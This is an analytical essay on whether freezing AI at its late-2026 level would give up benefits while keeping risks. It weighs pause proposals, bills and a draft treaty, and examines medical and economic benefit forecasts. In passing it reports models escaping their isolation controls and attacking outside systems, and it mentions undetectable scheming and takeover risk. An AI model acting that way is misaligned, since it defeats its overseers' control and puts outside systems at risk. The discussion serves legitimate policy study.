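# Would freezing AI at its current level give up the benefits and keep the risks?

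## The argument and its five premises

A freeze on AI would stop the best systems from becoming more capable, with no set end date, while people kept using the systems that already exist. Some campaigners and researchers want roughly this, and others want a shorter pause or slower progress. One objection is that now would be the worst time to stop. Today's systems can already help an attacker break into computer networks, and perhaps help someone make a biological weapon, but they can't yet cure most diseases or make economies grow much faster. A freeze now would leave the existing dangers in place and give up the benefits still to come.

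The objection is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, answer a medical question and look for a gap in a proof. This breadth makes it dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or a thief exploit them. A freeze would hold the capability level (what the best systems can do) constant, but it would not limit the spread of those systems through firms, hospitals and households.

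As of December 2026, AI's current level is high. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, an essay on whether AI companies should halt on their own, contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 477* (2026) that AI is starting to work at the frontier of science, sometimes without human direction. AI systems are also highly capable of cyberattacks. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, a plea to the companies, notes that several of them have reported models that got round the controls meant to isolate them and then attacked outside computer systems. AI also does much of the work of building AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026), takes a November report on Anthropic's own research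 as a sign that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is much nearer than people had believed. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of November that AI cannot yet build its own successor without any human involvement, though it may be able to soon (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

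### The premises and who holds them

No advocate of faster development seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Different people hold its parts, some of them reject its conclusion, and joining the parts takes five premises:

1. Most of AI's benefits need systems more capable than today's.
2. The dangers of today's systems would remain after a freeze.
3. More capable AI would reduce those dangers.
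4. The freeze would last long enough for the world to lose the benefits, and not merely wait for them.
5. The new dangers of going on are smaller than the gains.

Amodei accepts the first premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he warns that not building it would deprive humanity of benefits on that scale. The same essay calls on companies to slow down. Solowey and Huddleston, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warn that a freeze could be devastating to AI's potential benefits. Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole give a longer list of benefits in R Street's *Stop the AI Pause*, their response to a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. They had heard at the Cleveland Clinic about using AI to detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and they expected AI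 to lower the cost of nuclear power and help control fusion reactors.

Part of that list fits poorly with premise 1, though. By their own account, AI was already helping to run fission reactors in 2023, and detecting tumours does not obviously require a stronger general-purpose model. Ralston objects on similar grounds that the benefits of today's models have only begun to reach people, and that specialised AI, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold or the software in self-driving cars, could keep improving without any dangerous general system.

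Premise 2, that present dangers would outlast a freeze, is harder to dispute because the models would stay in use, but people can still disagree about how large those dangers are. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, calls today's AI "astonishingly effective at hacking" and would not be surprised by billions of dollars in damage. Decker nonetheless sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. On that estimate, premise 2 is true, but societies could live with the danger for some time, which weakens the case for advancing AI quickly to get past it.

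The belief that stronger AI would make the world safer from weaker AI goes back at least to the 2023 debate. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole wrote that good actors would need AI to block bad ones, and they cited the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty on biological weapons and rushed to develop them. Their argument assumes that each advance helps defenders more than attackers, even though attackers would have the better systems too.

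The most developed case on how long a halt would last comes from wolajacy (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, who also comes closest to stating the whole argument. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* argues that never developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, would be worse than a moderate risk to humanity's existence. In this account, AI progress is driven by Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, and by growth in investment, which works faster but depends on debt prices and market sentiment. A pause would break the momentum and frighten investors, who would be slow to return, and AI would enter a "winter" in which only the slow improvement of chips drove progress. Decker reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that nobody will ever be able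 to prove that an AI system is not secretly scheming, so a pause that waits for proof would never end.

Katja Grace, who wants dangerous AI stopped soon, finds the fear that a pause would become permanent strange. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if the technology is as good as its supporters believe, people will remember that they want it. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, also reject a choice between now and never. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, but they want to take the time to do it properly. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, does concede some of the fear. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*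 raises a worry it credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that AI development could become taboo and the world would then lose both the benefits and AI's help against other threats. PauseAI proposes stating in advance the conditions for starting again.

The last premise divides people most sharply, because it compares known things with unknown ones. wolajacy accepts a moderate existential risk in exchange for superintelligence. Even people inside the AI companies dispute whether the risk is moderate. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted by Smith (2026) in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. That is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases, but it comes from someone who believes that Anthropic is trying its best.

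### What follows from what

Premises 1 and 2 show that a freeze has drawbacks. People would go without the cures that better systems might have found, and they would live with the hacking and the weapons risk that exist already. But those dangers would also remain if development continued, because building a stronger model does not remove the weaker one, so they cannot settle which option is better.

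A little notation makes the point exact. Let B be the value of the benefits that need more capable AI, and s the share of B that a freeze would forfeit: near 1 if the world never resumes, near 0 if it resumes quickly. Let D be the harm that today's systems would do over the same years if nothing better came along, r the part of D that better AI would prevent, and N the expected harm from the new systems themselves. A freeze then costs sB + D. Going on costs (D − r) + N. Going on is the better choice when

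sB + r > N

and D, the danger that gives the argument much of its force, has dropped out.

The present danger, D, still matters. Better AI can only prevent harm that would otherwise happen, so r can never exceed D, and a large D leaves room for a large gain. Whether the gain is real depends on premise 3. If stronger models help attackers more than defenders, r is negative, and continuing makes the existing dangers worse, even without counting the new ones. If a halt would also lose few of the benefits, nothing on the left-hand side can outweigh N. The conclusion therefore needs premise 5, which needs some support from either the claim that better AI brings safety or the claim that a halt would lose the benefits.

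Invented figures show how the safer choice can depend on the risk that new systems add. Suppose today's systems carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, which adds up to a little under 10% over a ten-year freeze. Suppose also that better AI would halve the yearly chance, bringing the ten-year total to a little under 5%. Continuing development would then reduce the existing risk by almost five percentage points. If the new systems add a 3% chance of an equally bad catastrophe, continuing is safer. If they add 10%, continuing is much more dangerous, and only the benefits could still justify it.

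The share s is rarely exactly zero, because some people lose out even when a benefit is only delayed. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A delayed cure doesn't help patients who die before it arrives, even if humanity eventually gets it. Premise 4 makes the much larger claim that later generations would go without it too.

The evidence that matters therefore depends on whether the case against a freeze rests on safety or on lost benefits. If stronger AI protects people from attacks, even a short pause would make them less safe, and the relevant evidence is about hackers, defenders and vaccines. If the fear is that a halt would never end, the relevant evidence is about politics and investment, and the objection largely doesn't apply to a halt with a credible way out. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate,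 includes one such proposal, David Manheim's suggestion of a monitoring agency modelled on the American drug regulator. On one version of the idea, the pause would last only until the agency existed.

Together, the five premises support the claim that continuing is better than freezing now, but they do not quite establish that today's level is the worst place to stop. That would also require showing that stopping at the next level, or the one after, would be better. The next models might be far more useful to attackers and still lead to few cures. At almost any level short of the last, some benefits will be out of reach and some dangers already present, so pointing to both is not enough on its own to treat the models of December 2026 as a special case.

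### Three other arguments against halting

Opponents of a halt usually give several reasons together. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. The benefits belong to premise 1 and the confidence about safety to premise 5, but the point about authoritarian states is a separate argument. If every company and government stopped, and each could verify that the others had, that point would no longer apply, but the complaint about keeping the dangers and losing the cures still would.

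The argument from rivals is that if careful developers stop, less careful ones will overtake them. R Street's 2023 reply made this point about China, and the distrust is mutual. When heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, China called it a "Cold War tactic", as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported. The blogger Scott Alexander, who shares the worry about rivals, would prefer a global pause, ideally of decades. If nobody can get one, Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, wants safety-minded companies to stay ahead and then pause together for as long as their lead allows. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the course he opposes. Buterin objects that this fallback is in practice the ordinary race, run by people who think of themselves as the good side.

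The worry about rivals is also hard to reconcile with premise 4. If China carried on, AI would keep advancing, and new cures could come from Chinese laboratories. Democracies might lose influence or security, and perhaps access to the medicines if China withheld them, but the world would not have lost the benefits. Both arguments can be partly right only if the halt is only partly observed, or if one argument applies only when the other fails.

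The doubt about enforcement is that parties might cheat even after governments have signed an agreement. Carlsmith (2026) explains in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that governments can monitor computing power fairly well, because frontier AI needs a great many chips from a narrow supply chain, but that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor. As algorithms improve, the same chips yield more capability, so any computing power that evades the agreement can do more each year, which makes the halt less stable. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, presents this as a difficulty to overcome and favours building the ability to restrain development.

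The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator*, an interactive model, shows how easily doubts about enforcement get mixed up with the claim that stronger AI protects people. By default, its pause scenario assumes that work continues in twelve secret laboratories, that each has a 38% chance of getting its AI catastrophically wrong, and that all twelve must get it right to avoid disaster. Together, these assumptions give a 99.7% chance of disaster. A separate setting, 15% by default, represents the defensive technology that a pause would hold back. Only that setting concerns premise 3, and the total comes almost entirely from the assumption that the pause fails.

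Finally, some people oppose a halt now because they think safety research needs stronger models to study. *Why I'm not doing PauseAI* argues that someone working in the 1990s on how to make AI do what people intend would not have worked on language models, because there were none worth studying. The post also predicted that language models would never become agents that act on their own, which has proved wrong, but the point about needing real systems does not depend on that prediction. Alexander's fallback plan follows the same reasoning and saves the pause for when researchers can work with systems on the brink of superintelligence. *AI pause the case for ASAP* lists this argument among the usual reasons for pausing later, along with the fear of using up the public's patience too early, and disputes them all. This disagreement is about when to halt, since someone can believe that safety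 work needs one more generation of models, want a freeze straight after it, and be willing to give up the cures for a while.

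## What a freeze, a pause and a slowdown would each stop

Supporters of a halt disagree about what should stop as well as when. An "AI freeze" could mean a ban on training bigger models or a ban on building data centres. A training ban would hold the best models near their present level while more people came to use them, whereas a construction ban would let models keep improving but make it harder to serve more users.

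The words freeze, pause and slowdown describe how completely progress stops and for how long. Unlike a freeze, a pause ends on a set date or once stated conditions are met. A slowdown, such as the pacing Amodei asks for, lets capability keep rising, but more slowly. These words don't specify which activities have to stop.

### The activities a halt could cover

Companies train a frontier model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. The calculations gradually set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Large training runs are the obvious thing to ban because, as Carlsmith noted, governments can monitor the chips fairly well.

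Research on training methods also makes models stronger, and it needs far less equipment. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips could after two years do work that would once have needed nine times as many. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed about sevenfold. A law that limits chips but leaves research alone would therefore slow progress without stopping it.

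Companies use data centres to train new models and to run existing ones, so a limit on building them would affect both progress and everyday use. A ban on future releases of model weights wouldn't affect models whose weights are already published, because anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run them, and the company can't take the copies back.

A government could also restrict the use of existing models, which would reduce present dangers but take away benefits too. It could include or exempt specialised AI.

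### The six-month letter and the data-centre bill

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the open letter that R Street answered. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the developers didn't agree quickly. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The laboratories kept training, and the best models are now far more capable than GPT-4.

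The letter asked to pause only large training runs, which left people free to use the models they had. It asked for at least six months, which is a short time to wait for a cure. Although "at least" left room for a longer pause, the fear of losing AI's benefits for good has little to do with what the letter asked for.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, quotes the letter at length in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced on 25 March. Unlike the letter, his bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres. These include any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with very dense or liquid-cooled equipment. Companies could still train any model they liked in the centres they already had. But the definition of a centre includes its server racks, so the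 ban on upgrades would probably stop companies from installing newer chips there.

The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws that met a long list of requirements, and had expressly lifted it in one of them. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the gains, and prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws. The moratorium has no end date, so it could last a long time if Congress failed to agree on even one part of the list.

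The sponsors of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act call it a "reasonable pause" to AI development (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy and opposes the bill, also treats it as a pause. In *Press Play To Continue*, he argues that frontier progress depends on new data centres, so a ban on building them would crash the AI market and halt the progress it funds. That is plausible for the largest future models, but the bill is better described as a slowdown of uncertain size, because improving methods would still make existing chips more productive, perhaps at a faster rate than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to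 the use of AI in research.

Leicht also objects that a halt in one country would send computing power, money and skilled people elsewhere, and that the export ban would not prevent this, because supply chains move. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, agree that halting in one country is not enough. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause.

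The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). When the Senate bill appeared, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber.

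### The pause and the superintelligence ban

In August Sanders wrote to the heads of leading AI companies asking them to pause voluntarily, as Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported. On 3 September he called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, unveiled the bill on 23 September.

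The pause on advanced AI would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules, while the ban on superintelligence would be permanent. After the pause, companies would submit plans before developing a system and get approval before deploying it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who violated the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

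*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual. The definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because it includes systems that only match people, the ban would take effect much earlier than a ban on superintelligence in the usual sense.

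The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, and this ban may cover models people already use. The traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and deceiving humans. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research on smarter AI. If that description is accurate, the bill would outlaw the leading models of 2026. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised medical breakthroughs. Both could be right, since the bill might allow a model that reads X-rays but ban the best general-purpose ones.

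The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose description of misbehaving AI agents Sanders had cited, replied, "Pause to do what?" According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel thinks pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely. He would support a later pause to make sure that systems about to start rapid self-improvement were well monitored and aligned, meaning that they reliably pursued what people intended. He also warned that companies would keep accumulating computing power during a halt. This build-up, known as a compute overhang, could allow a sudden jump in capability when training resumed. The worry applies to the September bill, whose summary lists no limit on construction. It applies much less to the March bill, which limits construction but lets training continue. If Congress passed both bills, it would avoid most of the domestic build-up.

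Neither bill is close to becoming law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the September bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement. After the midterm elections, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and again urged Congress to pass both the pause and the ban (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

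### The draft international agreement

The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt is an agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in disaster. They presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both large training runs and research on better methods.

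The limits on training are based on the number of calculations used, measured in FLOP. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Some existing models exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so training it again would be illegal, but people could keep using it. Scher and colleagues expect better methods to make a model trained at the limit more capable by the time an agreement took effect.

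To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement permits, or training new ones. The research ban would cover work that leads towards more capable general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Self-driving cars and other specialised systems would be explicitly exempt.

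The restrictions could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have spent years solving alignment problems and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to continue development. These conditions require less than the proof that Decker says nobody will ever have, but nobody knows how long they would take to meet. They concede that the world would go without some beneficial capabilities in the meantime.

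Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such an agreement today, and therefore propose reaching it in stages. Countries would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add more burdensome restrictions as support grew. AI capabilities would presumably keep rising during the early stages, so the halt would fix them at a higher level than that of December 2026.

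The permission to keep using existing models may not last that long. Scher and colleagues say that governments would have to control the use of a trained model, as well as the training of new ones, if its use alone could cause a catastrophe or if it could automate much of AI development. They designed the agreement around the models of 2025. AI now does much of the work of building AI, so by their reasoning an agreement signed today might need to restrict some of the systems the draft leaves unrestricted.

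### Which proposals the argument fits

The table compares what each proposal would do if it took effect as written. The entries for the superintelligence bill are based on its sponsors' summary and Reason's reading of the text.

| Activity | 2023 letter | Data-centre bill | Superintelligence bill | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Paused above GPT-4 | Free in existing centres | Paused, then by approval | Banned above 10^24 FLOP |
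| Research on methods | Free | Free | Unclear | Banned if it advances general AI |
| Data-centre construction | Free | Banned, with upgrades | No limit listed | Chips monitored |
| Release of weights | No rule | No rule | Banned for models with a listed trait | No separate rule |
| Use of existing models | Free | Free, within existing capacity | Banned for models with a listed trait | Free |
| Specialised AI | Free | Free, within existing capacity | Free without a listed trait | Exempt |
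| End | After at least six months | When Congress passes the required laws | Pause: once rules exist. Ban: never | When safety conditions hold |

None of the four proposals is exactly the freeze criticised in the argument, an open-ended halt to all gains in capability. The draft agreement comes closest, because it limits both training and research and sets no date for resuming. But it exempts specialised AI, and if such systems can deliver many of the hoped-for cures, the halt would give up much less than people making the argument assume. The agreement would do the most damage if the cures required general systems and the safety conditions were impossible to meet.

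The argument that a freeze would give up the benefits of AI and keep the risks mostly doesn't apply to the data-centre bill, because capability would keep rising under it. A better objection to the bill is that a shortage of computing power would slow the spread of today's useful models, and developers might build more dangerous ones anyway.

The superintelligence bill is harder to classify because it combines a pause with a permanent ban. The pause could be short if the new department got to work quickly, but the ban would rule out any benefit that needs AI as capable as people across a broad range of tasks. The fear of losing the benefits is therefore well founded for this bill, but the charge that a halt keeps the present dangers fits it badly, at least on Reason's reading, because the bill would make the most dangerous existing models illegal to use in the United States. Americans would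 also lose the benefits of those models, while people abroad could keep running any whose weights were already public.

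## Why proponents think the large benefits need more capable AI

The fullest case for the first premise, that most of AI's benefits need systems more capable than today's, is about medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei predicted that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. Those 5 to 10 years start only once someone has built what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and controlling laboratory robots. It could work alone for weeks, and a company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

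Today's models can already do some of what Amodei said powerful AI could do, such as proving unsolved theorems. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he still put powerful AI in the future, and thought it likely if the trend of the past decade continued for another year or two. In September, he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. On his account, the largest benefits require more capable AI than a freeze would allow.

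### An AI biologist

Amodei, who used to work in biology, imagines AI as a virtual biologist rather than a tool for analysing data. It would do the whole job, including designing experiments, running them through robots or human assistants, and inventing new ways of measuring things. This is his reply to the many biologists who have doubted that AI can transform their field, because software that analyses data can't make the data any better.

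He thinks this would matter so much because a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He estimates that about one a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of it. One of his examples is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. It comes from a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it this way. He also notes that the same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, often in projects nobody thought promising, which suggests to him that talent is scarcer than money or luck. If so, millions of artificial researchers might make such discoveries at ten times the present rate.

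This history is suggestive, but Amodei leaves out equally clever ideas that failed. Some of the 25 years may also have been spent waiting for other tools, such as cheap genome sequencing. He calls the tenfold figure a guess.

Amodei stops at roughly tenfold because research needs more than intelligence. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Some data don't exist yet, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits change slowly, and nobody can break the laws of physics. Once one of these limits progress, extra intelligence stops helping. Amodei therefore doubts that AI could achieve a century of progress in a single year. Over a longer period, he expects it to get round some of these obstacles, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals.

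Even so, he thinks cancer deaths and new cases might fall by 95% or more, and lifespans might double to about 150 years. He is less confident about reducing poverty, because economic growth depends more on institutions and politics.

### General workers or specialised tools

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work across the economy, thinks specialised AI could not produce these cures. If it could, a halt to general-purpose models would give up much less. In the discussion below Barnett (2026), *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, a reader suggested speeding up biological tools such as AlphaFold while slowing down language models. Barnett answered that AlphaFold would do much less for human health than general digital workers able to replace people in many kinds of job. New treatments need factories, suppliers and hospitals as well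 as discoveries. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners depended on other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. For similar reasons, he expects that better medical AI alone would not cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's.

Barnett also thinks the usefulness of general AI systems is inseparable from their danger: "Their utility is precisely what makes them risky." If he is right, exempting specialised AI from a halt, as the draft international agreement does, would preserve fewer of the benefits than it seems to. In *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, Thayer (2026) instead proposes that AI companies switch from AI self-improvement to cancer research. That would work only if companies could develop the abilities cancer research needs without the ones that make AI dangerous.

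Barnett and the economist Ege Erdil make a broader version of the argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They calculate that research and development accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and investment in equipment and other capital for about half. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They therefore expect AI that does ordinary work to add far more to the economy than AI confined to research. They also judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only 6 of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

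Barnett and Erdil make this point partly to criticize Amodei, who they think puts too much weight on research. If they are right, AI will replace many workers before it produces most of the cures. The MRI example, though, supports a weaker conclusion than Barnett draws from it. It shows that medicine depends on other industries, but human workers built the helium plants and could also build what the next treatments need. General AI might make this work much faster without being necessary for it.

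### What the growth models compare

Economic models give a rough idea of how much growth depends on more capable AI. In late 2025 Anthropic's economists estimated that the AI models then available could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in American labour productivity, as TIME reported. That would double the average rate since 2019. The estimate assumes that these AI models spread fully through the economy within a decade, but it doesn't assume any better ones.

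In September 2026 Anthropic published three scenarios for 2030. In the modest one, people use AI for only 4% of tasks, and the economy is 1.6% larger than it would otherwise be (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). In the middle one, AI can do half of all knowledge work, mostly on its own, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate (Fortune, *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, 2026). In the extreme one, AI does nearly all knowledge work, and growth reaches 15% a year. The economy is 32% larger by 2030 in this scenario, according to the technical paper behind the scenarios, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026).

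The extreme scenario would probably require recursively self-improving AI, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. The largest gains would then depend on the development that Amodei most wants to slow. But the scenarios also differ in how widely people use AI, so capability alone doesn't account for the difference in gains. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's work on the subject, told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

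The research organisation RAND compares a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which it can replace them completely. Annual growth is higher in Agent World by a mean of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. RAND treats the results as an upper bound because they assume that developers have made advanced AI safe and deployed it successfully. In the notation used earlier, that assumption sets N, the expected harm from new systems, to zero. Tool World is also a poor stand-in for a freeze in December 2026, because existing models already do long tasks on their own and would continue to do so.

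Outside economists tend to expect less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 of them, along with AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of very rapid progress by 2030, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. The experts expected growth of around 4% a year in that scenario. The survey ended in February 2026, before the sharp acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer, so the 14% is probably out of date. The growth forecast is less affected because it already assumes rapid progress, and it is still far below Anthropic's 15%.

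Other forecasts go higher. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects growth scenarios ranging from a modest boost, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to the 30% a year or more that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks possible by the end of the decade. These estimates are too far apart to give a useful figure for the benefits a freeze would give up. The models still support the claim that more capable AI would bring more growth, provided it is safe and people use it.

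### One drug, from target to approval

A drug project shows where greater intelligence would save time. It usually begins with a target, often a protein that plays a part in a disease. Insilico Medicine, which develops drugs with AI, used its software to choose an enzyme called TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It then used AI to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks the enzyme. The two steps took about 18 months.

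The table shows how long the later steps usually take and how many projects get through each one. The figures come from a model that Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published in 2010, so they describe drug development before modern AI.

| Step | Typical time | Share that pass | What greater intelligence could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a molecule for a known target | 4.5 years | 51% | Most of it |
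| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 year | 69% | Some tests, if software can predict toxicity |
| Phase 1: safety and dose in a few people | 1.5 years | 54% | The search for the right dose |
| Phase 2: first evidence of benefit in patients | 2.5 years | 34% | Little, unless the drug works very well |
| Phase 3: confirmation in many patients | 2.5 years | 70% | Little, unless the drug works very well |
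| Review by regulators | 1.5 years | 91% | The paperwork |

These steps add up to 13.5 years. Insilico saved at least three of them at the design stage, but it still took about four years to go from choosing rentosertib as its candidate to publishing results from a phase 2 trial with 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres among patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 millilitres among those taking a placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

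Other drugs found with AI or related software have had mixed results. Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped a treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels in 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which came from physics simulation and machine learning, met its main goals in two phase 3 trials reported late that year. All these projects began with specialised software years before today's frontier models existed, so AI can speed up drug design without being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

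Human trials and review take eight years in the Eli Lilly model, close to Amodei's estimate of seven to eight years for the regulatory pipeline. This is a problem for his timetable, because a drug on the usual schedule would have to enter human trials by September 2028 to be approved by September 2036, the latest date in his range. A drug approved in 2031 would have had to enter trials in 2023.

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need large trials to detect the benefit. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, but COVID was spreading so quickly that researchers soon had enough infections to see that the vaccines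 worked. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease may have to run for years before any difference appears. Amodei hopes AI will find early signs, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predict the outcome, but researchers would first have to check those signs against what later happens to patients.

More capable AI might help more by choosing better drugs than by speeding up their trials. In the Eli Lilly model, only about 12% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, and phase 2 has the lowest pass rate. If AI doubled the phase 2 pass rate to 68%, the same number of drugs entering trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if the trials took just as long. AI might also find ways to target more proteins. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas 2026) cites research that existing methods cannot make drugs against around 85% of proteins. These include p53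 and c-Myc, which are important in cancer and which researchers have been trying to target for decades.

### Cancer research and its bottlenecks

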